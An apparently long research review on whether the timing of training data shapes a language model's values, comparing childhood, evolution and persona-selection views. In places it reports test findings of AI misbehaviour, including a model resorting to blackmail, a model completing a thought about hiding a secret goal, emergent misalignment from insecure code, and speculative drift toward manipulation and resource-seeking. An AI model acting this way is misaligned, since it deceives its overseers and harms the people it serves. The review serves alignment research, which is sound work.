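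The paper's five random seeds seem to apply to the sampling of answers, since the SafeBeam results have no such variation. If so, each starting point was tested with a single pretraining run, and the differences could partly be due to chance. The models did write their own answers to harmful requests, which is closer to real use than picking a letter in a multiple-choice test. But the tests cover refusal and give little evidence about honesty or what a model would do with power.

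### The same amount, earlier or later

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, trained every model on the same set of written music, using each piece exactly once. They mixed none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the music into the pretraining text and used the rest in post-training. They then fine-tuned every model on chemistry and measured how much music it had forgotten.

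Right after post-training, the models that had seen music only in post-training predicted it best. After the later chemistry training, the models that had seen some music early predicted it better. The paper reports in one place that retention kept improving as the early share grew, and in another that an intermediate share was best, but in both accounts some early exposure beat none.

In another experiment, every model practised music in post-training until it stopped improving. This time, some models had extra early exposure to music, so the total dose was not equal. Their scores were almost the same as the other models' at first and differed only after the chemistry training. A test at the end of post-training can therefore miss a benefit of early teaching.

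Feng and colleagues explain the result with a two-layer linear network, similar to the ones Kleinman and colleagues used. Weights in this network grow in proportion to their size, so a feature that starts at zero stays at zero. Ordinary text never uses some of the features that music needs, so a network trained only on ordinary text has to learn music by changing features it also uses for other things. The chemistry training then reverses those changes.

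A little music in the pretraining text changes this, because the network then learns the feature as if it had a reduced strength:

effective strength = share of music in the pretraining text × strength of the feature in music

A feature with a strength of 50 in music has an effective strength of 1 if music makes up 2% of the text. If that is enough for the network to learn the feature during pretraining, post-training can use it, and the chemistry training does not change it because chemistry does not use it. Unlike in entrenchment, the early learning lasts only as long as nothing in later training pushes the network to change it.

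The main experiments used models with 135 million weights, but the general benefit of early exposure also appeared at 1 billion weights and across four combinations of music, chemistry and instruction-following. The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. The same mechanism could apply to good behaviour if that behaviour relied on features that ordinary text and later fine-tuning don't use, but honesty and kindness probably rely on features that ordinary text uses all the time.

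### Values from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, applied a similar control to values. The study tests the proposal by Aydin and colleagues to raise models like children, and three of the proposal's five authors worked on the study. The team began with a constitution for the model, then had another model write first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, including all those that a classifier rated as harmful. Each comment reflects on the passage before it in light of the constitution. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.5% of the training text.

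One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining. Another had no comments in its training data until midtraining, when it went through the same documents again and learned only from the comments, so both models learned from exactly the same tokens. A third model trained on every comment twice, throughout pretraining and again in midtraining. The largest models had 3 billion weights and learned from 500 billion tokens. All the models then had the same post-training, on conversations in the style of the comments.

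The researchers tested the models on dilemmas that the training had never targeted. In one, an AI finds that someone has faked the results of a trial of a life-saving drug, and must choose between reporting the fraud and keeping quiet so that patients can still get the drug. Among the larger models, the one trained on the comments from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model, which did no better than a model trained without comments. The early model also scored 14 points higher on difficult questions about the constitution. It prioritized truthfulness and justice, whereas the midtraining model prioritized learning and creativity.

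The midtraining model, however, resisted attacks at least as well as the early model, which suggests that late teaching is enough for refusing harmful requests. Training on the comments twice gave little extra benefit on values, so the early model's advantage there probably did not come from the amount of exposure.

The effect of early teaching lasted fairly well. After the team trained the models on 60,000 chemistry examples, all of them did worse on values, but the models taught early still did better than the others. Early teaching did not protect their refusals in the same way. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60% across the models. Adding 3,000 safety examples to the chemistry data brought it back to about 2%.

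This is the best evidence so far that the timing of a lesson about values matters when the amount stays the same. But it does not show a sensitive period early in training, because the model taught early was still being trained on comments until pretraining ended. Its advantage could come from spreading the lesson over many different contexts. Showing a sensitive period would have required teaching a model early, then stopping, and comparing it with a model given the same lesson later.

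The early model may also have done better because it learned each harmful document together with its comment, while the midtraining model learned them at different times. When the researchers stopped a smaller version of the early model from learning the harmful documents but kept the comments, its advantage on questions about the constitution almost disappeared. Midtraining in this study was also a cooldown stage, in which developers usually lower the learning rate, so late comments may have changed the weights less.

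The early advantage also depended on post-training, and on the dilemmas it showed up only when the post-training conversations matched the style of the comments. The researchers think post-training has to connect the assistant to the character from pretraining, a step they call persona binding. They also tried removing every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article about 21% as often as usual, while a model pretrained without the comments never did.

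The study used a single random seed. The team trained models at two sizes, but at 1.7 billion weights the early model's lead on the dilemmas was only about 4 points. The larger model's wider lead comes from one pair of runs. Minder and colleagues also had to compare the probabilities the models gave to each option, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely. The advantage grew with size, which is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to show a trend.

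### How well do late lessons hold?

In two other studies, models were taught values only late in training. These studies test how easily that teaching can be undone, including in much larger models, but they don't compare it with earlier teaching.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns trading jobs to ships' crews. They trained some models on documents about AIs that follow a charter, with rules such as giving priority to crews that have had fewer jobs, and others on documents about AIs that always pick the cheapest crew. The largest model had 110 billion weights and was trained on 190 million tokens of these documents in the main tests. Baines and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and picking the cheapest crew led to the same choice.

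When the principles conflicted, models followed the one from their documents. The charter model chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite principle. After that, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. By the paper's counts, the 45,000 to 80,000 tokens in the replacement examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents.

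This fits what Kleinman and colleagues found in their table-filling networks. The midtraining determined what the model did as long as the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, but a few clear examples were enough to change its behaviour. After the change, the charter model could still recite the charter and said it preferred to follow it, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the problem.

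Baines and colleagues also ran a test in which every fine-tuning example followed the charter, but none covered two of its seven rules. The largest model applied those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. The benefit shrank when the midtraining documents described the rules without showing an AI applying them.

Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the charter documents. In a model with 26 billion weights, they raised charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. In the Claude experiments, by contrast, gains from constitution documents survived reinforcement learning, though that training had rewarded harmless behaviour. Baines and colleagues also cite a study by Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI, in which the effects of midtraining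 tended to disappear when the models were later trained to reason.

Most of the results come from one run per condition, and the task is a simplified game. An advantage of the invented world is that the models cannot have seen the charter in pretraining. But no model trained on the charter documents from the start of pretraining, so the study doesn't show whether teaching the charter earlier would have made its effects more resistant to the 164 examples.

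Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, taught a model with 8 billion weights to take animal suffering into account. One version learned from about 2,500 documents written like institutional reports, and another from a similar number of questions and answers. On a test of 26 questions about situations such as farming and wildlife management, the version trained on documents scored 76.8% and the other scored 40.4%. A language model scored the answers, and nobody has checked its judgements against those of human experts.

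Brazilek and Tidmarsh then trained both versions on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9% and 41.7%, and after 5,000 they were nearly equal, at 52.2% and 51.7%. The initial gap can't show that documents teach values better, because the documents contained 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the answers only 0.19 million, and that difference in quantity could explain the gap by itself. The disappearance of the gap after a small amount of unrelated training is more informative.

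This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found that documents added late in training still had a clear effect after 2.15 million conversations. Brazilek and Tidmarsh point out that their own model had already been through post-training when it was trained on the documents, whereas Tice and colleagues started from a base model. Even the models that Tice and colleagues gave the documents late were also trained on about a hundred times as many synthetic tokens. Both explanations could be right, and no experiment has varied one factor without the other.

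### A design that would separate timing from dose

To separate timing from dose, researchers would need to give several models a fixed amount of text about good behaviour, say 500 million tokens, at a different point in each model's training, such as the start, the middle or the end. Each model would see this block of text once, with nothing similar before or after it. The block would make up the same share of the training mix each time, so that later lessons would not also be more concentrated. Shinnick and colleagues used this kind of design for their lesson about piles of symbols, and the macaque and blurred-picture experiments were similar, but none of the studies of good behaviour has used it.

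Even this design has a problem, because in a run of fixed length

training after the lesson = total training − training up to the end of the lesson

A lesson taught at the start of training therefore has longer to fade, and later learning also has longer to build on it. A similar problem kept researchers from separating the effects of age and length of stay in the Romanian studies, but developers can choose when a model's training stops. A model that finishes its lesson at 100 billion tokens and stops training at 300 billion has had as much later training as one that finishes its lesson at 300 billion and stops at 500 billion. Comparing them would show whether the lesson's timing matters when the time for forgetting is equal. Their total training would differ, so the design also needs to compare models with the same total training.

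The learning rate needs its own control, because lowering it during training can create a sensitive period by itself. Some runs would use the usual schedule and others a constant rate. A second set of runs with ten times as much text would show how much the amount matters, and whether extra text late in training can make up for leaving it out earlier.

Each version would also need several runs with different random initial weights. Three starting points, two amounts and three repeats make 18 runs, which would cost about $630,000 at the price Tice and colleagues paid per model. The second learning-rate schedule would double that. Models that differ only in a late lesson could share their earlier training, which would reduce the cost somewhat.

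After identical post-training, the models would be fine-tuned further in ways that undid other lessons, such as on ordinary instructions or on data with a small share of examples that contradict the lesson. The tests would put each model in unfamiliar situations where it has tools and a goal, like the blackmail scenario, and would measure what it does as well as what it says. These tests would need larger models than most of the timing studies used. The effect might also not show up in very small models, since Minder and colleagues found most of the early advantage on dilemmas only at their larger size.

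## Is pretraining more like a childhood, like evolution, or like neither?

Nobody has run such an experiment on good behaviour, so the case for teaching a model its values early still rests partly on the comparison with childhood. Some researchers compare pretraining with evolution instead, which would make later training the equivalent of childhood. Others think pretraining produces many characters and post-training picks one. These views differ on how much a small amount of late training can achieve, so existing experiments can partly test them.

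### Childhood: character has to come early

In online essays from 2026, several writers agree with Aydin and colleagues that developers should raise a model like a child. One of them proposes a moral curriculum within pretraining. The model would first read simple cases of harm, care, trust and deception, then the same patterns in more varied forms, then cases in which good principles conflict, and finally stories about powerful agents who act with restraint.

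The essayist reasons that a model with moral categories will learn something moral from whatever it reads next. A novel about a betrayal would teach it about trust, whereas a model without those categories would learn only the plot. This is an entrenchment argument, because later learning builds on the early lesson. The essayist wants a model's values to be so bound up with its other abilities that nobody could remove them without damaging those abilities, but admits that developers would also find such values hard to correct.

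Another essay starts from attachment theory. People remember almost nothing of the first years that shape them, and a model likewise keeps no record of its training except its weights. A child who feels secure with a caregiver can make mistakes and learn from them, and the essayist wants to give models similar security. In some training examples, the model's character would act against one of its values, someone would explain what went wrong and why it mattered, and the relationship would continue. Developers would then test the character in unfamiliar situations.

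The same essayist designed an experiment to test whether this order of lessons matters, and registered the design in July 2026. It compares the developmental curriculum with material that also explains the reasons for good behaviour but has no such sequence, to see which produces values that hold up better under pressure. The essay appeared before there were any results. The design also places character training just after pretraining, not near the start of it, so even a clear success would not show that pretraining has a formative early period.

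If pretraining is like a childhood, a small dataset late in training should change a model's surface behavior more than its character, and the change should fade. The same data should have a more lasting effect if the model sees it earlier. In situations that post-training never covered, the model should act on the character it formed first.

### Evolution: pretraining supplies the inheritance

Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, calls pretraining "crappy evolution" in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He gives the example of a zebra, which can run after its mother within minutes of being born. It has had no time to learn this, so evolution must have built the ability in. Developers can't rerun evolution, so they train a network to imitate internet text, which gives it enough built-in knowledge and intelligence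 for reinforcement learning to work.

Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning, whereas pretraining passes on knowledge. By his count, human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain. Pretraining sets every weight in a model, and 70 billion weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Karpathy accepted that Patel was right to push back. He thinks pretraining does two separate things, collecting facts and building general methods for solving problems. He would like to keep the methods and remove many of the facts, because a model that relies less on memory might cope better with situations that internet text doesn't cover.

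Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, places pretraining somewhere between evolution and human learning in his February 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A human brain starts with its regions already connected to its inputs and outputs, but a model starts from random weights, so pretraining has to provide some of what humans get from evolution as well as some of what they learn in childhood.

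This would help explain why models need so much text. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, according to Patel. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for eighty years would get through about 10 billion words, so Llama 3's training text amounts to roughly a thousand lifetimes of reading. Amodei puts reinforcement learning in the same middle position as pretraining. He places what a model learns within a single conversation somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

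Karpathy and Amodei are talking mainly about abilities. One could go further and say that pretraining also gives a model its inherited temperament, and that post-training then raises it. If that is right, a small dataset late in training could matter a great deal, as a person's upbringing does even though it is very short compared with evolution. The start of pretraining would have no special importance, because inherited traits often weaken when they stop being useful, as when cave fish lose their eyes over many generations. Later text should therefore count for at least as much as early text. Where post-training gave no guidance, the model should fall back on something like instinct.

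### Persona selection: a cast of characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional villains and earlier chatbots. It does so because continuing a story well requires working out what the characters want and how they might act. For example, David might want a job when a former colleague asks him to recommend her for the same job, and the model has to predict what he does. Post-training, they say, then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They present this as a summary of ideas others had already put forward.

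The formal statement in *The Persona Selection Model* treats training examples as evidence. After pretraining, a model in effect has a set of guesses about whether the Assistant is helpful, rude or manipulative. Each example in post-training strengthens the guesses that would have predicted the Assistant's answer and weakens the others. The result is still a range of possible Assistants, so a conversation can bring out a different version from the usual one. For any two characters, the rule is

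new odds = old odds × (chance that A would write this ÷ chance that B would write this)

Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that the Assistant is a well-meaning programmer rather than a malicious one, and that a malicious programmer is five times as likely to write a certain kind of flawed code. One example of this code reduces the odds to about 20 to 1, and a second to about 4 to 1. After a third, the malicious programmer is slightly more likely. If the same code appears as material for a security course, both programmers are equally likely to write it, so the odds don't change. This is how the model explains emergent misalignment, and why presenting the code as security-course material mostly prevented it.

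Real training needs far more examples, because each one changes the weights only slightly. Even so, the rule implies that a rare character is not much harder to bring out than a common one. If the odds against it start at a million to one, nine examples of this strength make it the more likely character. But no amount of evidence can select a character that pretraining never supplied, because its starting probability is zero, and zero multiplied by anything is zero.

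Marks and colleagues therefore want developers to add new kinds of character to the training text, during pretraining or midtraining. Fiction has many murderous machines but few characters who are comfortable with being switched off or who have to cooperate with many copies of themselves.

Some of the evidence comes from odd generalisations. A model trained to use outdated bird names answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and claimed that the United States had 38 states. In another test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a private thought about hiding its secret goal. The model completed the thought by saying that its goal was to make paperclips, a common goal for rogue AIs in stories. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that Claude learned this in post-training.

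Researchers have also found a pattern of activity inside language models that separates assistant-like behaviour from other behaviour. Base models already have this pattern, and in them it seems to represent human characters who resemble an assistant. Post-training adds some new internal features, but in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

Critics say the model explains results too easily after the fact. Most insecure code comes from programmers who don't know any better, so if a language model trained on such code had stayed well behaved, supporters could have said it had adopted the character of an ordinary, careless programmer. Supporters reply that the flaws in the training data looked deliberate, because the answers added them for no apparent reason, and that the result with the bird names is hard to explain otherwise. The critics are right that successful predictions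 made in advance would be more convincing.

Even the model's supporters don't think post-training only adjusts the odds between existing characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message about a coin toss that would decide Claude's task. Heads meant a task Claude tends to prefer, and tails meant a harmful one. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%. Post-training had evidently affected how Claude wrote a user's words as well as the Assistant's.

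According to persona selection, a small late dataset should have a large and broad effect if it reveals what sort of character the Assistant is, and little effect otherwise. The timing of the evidence shouldn't matter, because each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the possible characters, and the order of multiplication doesn't change the result. Where post-training gave no guidance, the model should draw on whichever familiar character best suits the context. If two characters would have behaved identically throughout post-training, their relative odds stay as pretraining left them, even if they would act very differently elsewhere.

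### Comparing the predictions with the experiments

| Test | Childhood | Evolution | Persona selection | Findings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dataset late in training | Little lasting change | Large change | Large, broad change if the data reveal a character | Large, broad changes, some of which soon faded |
| Same text early or late | Early text lasts longer | No advantage for the start | No difference | Early text did better on values, but not on refusing harmful requests |
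| Situations that post-training left out | The character formed first | Inherited tendencies | A familiar character that suits the context | Claude fell back on pretraining, and behaved worse under another name |

Small datasets used late in training have had larger effects than the childhood view predicts. Training on the advice conversations nearly eliminated Claude's bad behaviour in tests that looked nothing like them, and narrow training on flawed code made other models malicious in general. Of the three views, only persona selection explains why training on one subject can change behaviour so far beyond it. The evolution view predicts that upbringing matters, but not that a person who learns to do careless work will go on to recommend crimes.

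Persona selection doesn't easily explain, however, why some late lessons faded. The model that Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained on documents about animal suffering scored much lower on their test after some training on ordinary instructions. Those instructions had nothing to do with animals, so they should have barely changed the odds that the Assistant cared about them. Forgetting explains the drop better, since training can overwrite what it doesn't exercise. Evolution comes closest to predicting this, because traits that nothing maintains tend to decay. The childhood view also predicts that late lessons will fade, but it leaves open why the advice to Claude's users worked so well.

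The best evidence for the childhood view comes from Minder and colleagues, whose models did better on moral dilemmas when the same comments about values appeared throughout pretraining rather than only at the end. Persona selection predicts no such gap. But the evolution view can explain it equally well, because the comments that started earlier also continued for longer. The results of Tice and colleagues point the other way, since before post-training their documents about AIs had the strongest effect when they came last.

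All three views predict that a model will fall back on pretraining when nothing else guides it, so Claude's blackmail does not help decide between them, even though it resembles a return to a character from early life. The effect of renaming the AI in the story is more informative. Persona selection easily explains it, since a new name suggests a different character, whereas a person with a settled character would not become more dangerous because someone called her by a different name.

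### Where training differs from growing up

The comparison with childhood also assumes that training resembles growing up in the ways that matter. One difference is that a child's experiences come in an order. She hears nursery rhymes before she reads the news, for example. A model normally reads much the same mixture of shuffled text throughout pretraining, so it has no early period with distinct experiences.

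During pretraining, the model changes even though the mixture of text does not. Models learn common words and short patterns first, and later refine their predictions of rarer ones. *The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that pretraining follows a compositional order, in which more complex skills build on simpler ones. Elgaar and Amiri found that their models went through the same stages whatever the order of the text. A model therefore learns different things from the same page at different points in training, much as a baby and a six-year-old take different things from the same bedtime story.

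If this reply is right, pretraining has an early period, but probably not one that would form a character. A model that is still learning which words go together can't learn much about honesty from a story about an honest robot. If there is a good time for such stories, it is more likely after the model can follow them, as Sam and colleagues suggest for safety data. Shuffling is also only a habit, and developers could choose the order of the text instead, as the essayists want them to.

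A more serious difference is that pretraining trains a model to predict what other people write, whereas a child speaks for herself. A child says "I'm hungry" when she is hungry, but a text predictor produces those words where people in its training text tended to say them. If a mother began "How are", a pure predictor would finish her sentence instead of answering her.

Children also have innate drives. Most want to play with other children without being taught to. A chess program has no such drives, so it could spend ten years in a loving family and learn only chess. Good care has its usual effect only on a creature that already wants comfort and company, and pretraining doesn't start with one.

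One argument for comparing pretraining to childhood is that children also learn by prediction. Eight-month-old babies can pick words out of a stream of speech using only how often some syllables follow others. This is a similarity in how children and models learn language, but it doesn't mean that the model has a self that someone could raise.

A stronger reply is that the Assistant, rather than the network, is the one who grows up. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs or goals to a network, but think it sensible to attribute them to a character that the network simulates. They use child-rearing as a guide to training. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, but one praised for playing a bully in the school play learns to act. Similarly, a model trained to write insecure code when the user explicitly asks for it doesn't become malicious in general. On this account,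 post-training is the stage most like a childhood, because the Assistant gets responses to its own behaviour, while pretraining is more like reading about thousands of other people's lives.

Developers can narrow the difference by giving the model something like its own voice during pretraining. Minder and colleagues did this with first-person comments, which may partly explain why their early lessons worked. But the network still learned those comments by predicting text, as it learned everything else.

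Pretraining also differs from childhood in plasticity, because developers can raise the learning rate again whenever they like. The comparison with sensitive periods is therefore a poor reason to fear that pretraining permanently limits what a model can learn later.

But early learning can last even without a falling learning rate. The image networks of Achille and colleagues had a critical period at a constant learning rate, and the late lesson about piles of symbols failed even at the best rate that Shinnick and colleagues tried. Raising the rate also changes everything the network has learned, not only the part that developers want to change, and it doesn't return the network to the state it was in before it learned the rest. Similarly, drugs or darkness can reopen a sensitive period in animals, but the right experience still has to follow.

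Developers save copies of a model during training, known as checkpoints, and can go back to one if something goes wrong. They can also train two copies differently from the same checkpoint and keep the better one. Parents can't return a child to an earlier stage of development. Checkpoints therefore weaken the warning that developers have only one chance to form a model's character.

Going back to a checkpoint does not change the finished model, though. Developers train another model in its place, which is more like having an identical twin of the three-year-old and raising the twin differently. The new model also has to relearn everything that came after the checkpoint, so developers who went back to a point one-fifth of the way through a run of 500 billion tokens would have to pay for the other 400 billion again. Checkpoints therefore let developers correct a mistake in pretraining at great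 expense, but whether a finished model's character can change is still an open question, and it is the one that matters to a developer who has found a fault just before release.

The comparison with childhood also assumes that the early years largely settle adult character, but the evidence for that in ordinary families is modest. A model that changed a good deal after pretraining would therefore not be very different from a person.

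### Could more reinforcement learning loosen pretraining's hold?

All three views assume that pretraining strongly influences the finished model. That influence may depend on how developers currently train models. Marks and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether post-training teaches a model much that is new. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption methods that were rare in their pretraining text. In another, small models trained on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire abilities the base model lacked.

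Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any pretraining. Networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go better than any person, with no human games to imitate. They had no characters to draw on, so their play didn't come from a persona. Marks and colleagues infer that a very large amount of post-training would give a language model more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character in its pretraining text.

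In their example of how this could begin, developers train an assistant to keep users interested. The model might learn to switch characters whenever a user's attention seemed to be slipping. None of the characters would aim to hold on to the user, but the model as a whole would behave as though it did. Someone who understood each character perfectly would still fail to predict what the model would do.

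Some forecasters expect a more gradual change, in which the Assistant stays but training for long, difficult tasks distorts it. A model that finishes more tasks by being slightly dishonest might come to apply the word "honest" more loosely. Habits such as gathering resources, which began as a means of helping users, might become goals in themselves. After enough of these changes, the Assistant would no longer resemble any character from pretraining, much as a bat's wing no longer looks like the forelimb it evolved from.

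There are also reasons to expect pretraining's influence to last. Reusing an existing character is an easy way for a network to fit its training, as long as developers reward behaviour that a helpful person might plausibly show. Marks and colleagues think this could change if models trained on tasks very remote from human life, such as running hundreds of factories directly. Text about earlier chatbots also ends up in the pretraining data of later models, giving each generation more detailed information about what an AI assistant is like. Marks and colleagues saw no clear sign that persona selection became a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is an impression rather than a measurement, and they are unsure whether it will continue to hold.

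The type of reward probably matters as much as the amount of training. This may be why reinforcement learning preserved the effect of Claude's constitution documents but weakened the effect of the charter documents.

Heavier post-training may also help show why pretraining has so much influence. If the reason is pretraining's size, that influence should weaken steadily as post-training grows. Under the spring law of Ji and colleagues, 100 billion tokens of alignment data would cut pretraining's advantage in the models of Tice and colleagues from 125:1 to 5:1. If pretraining were a critical period for character, the balance of data would matter much less, because no amount of later training could fully make up for what the model had missed. Developers could test which explanation is closer to the truth by varying the amount of post-training on copies of the same base model and comparing how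 the copies behave in unfamiliar situations.
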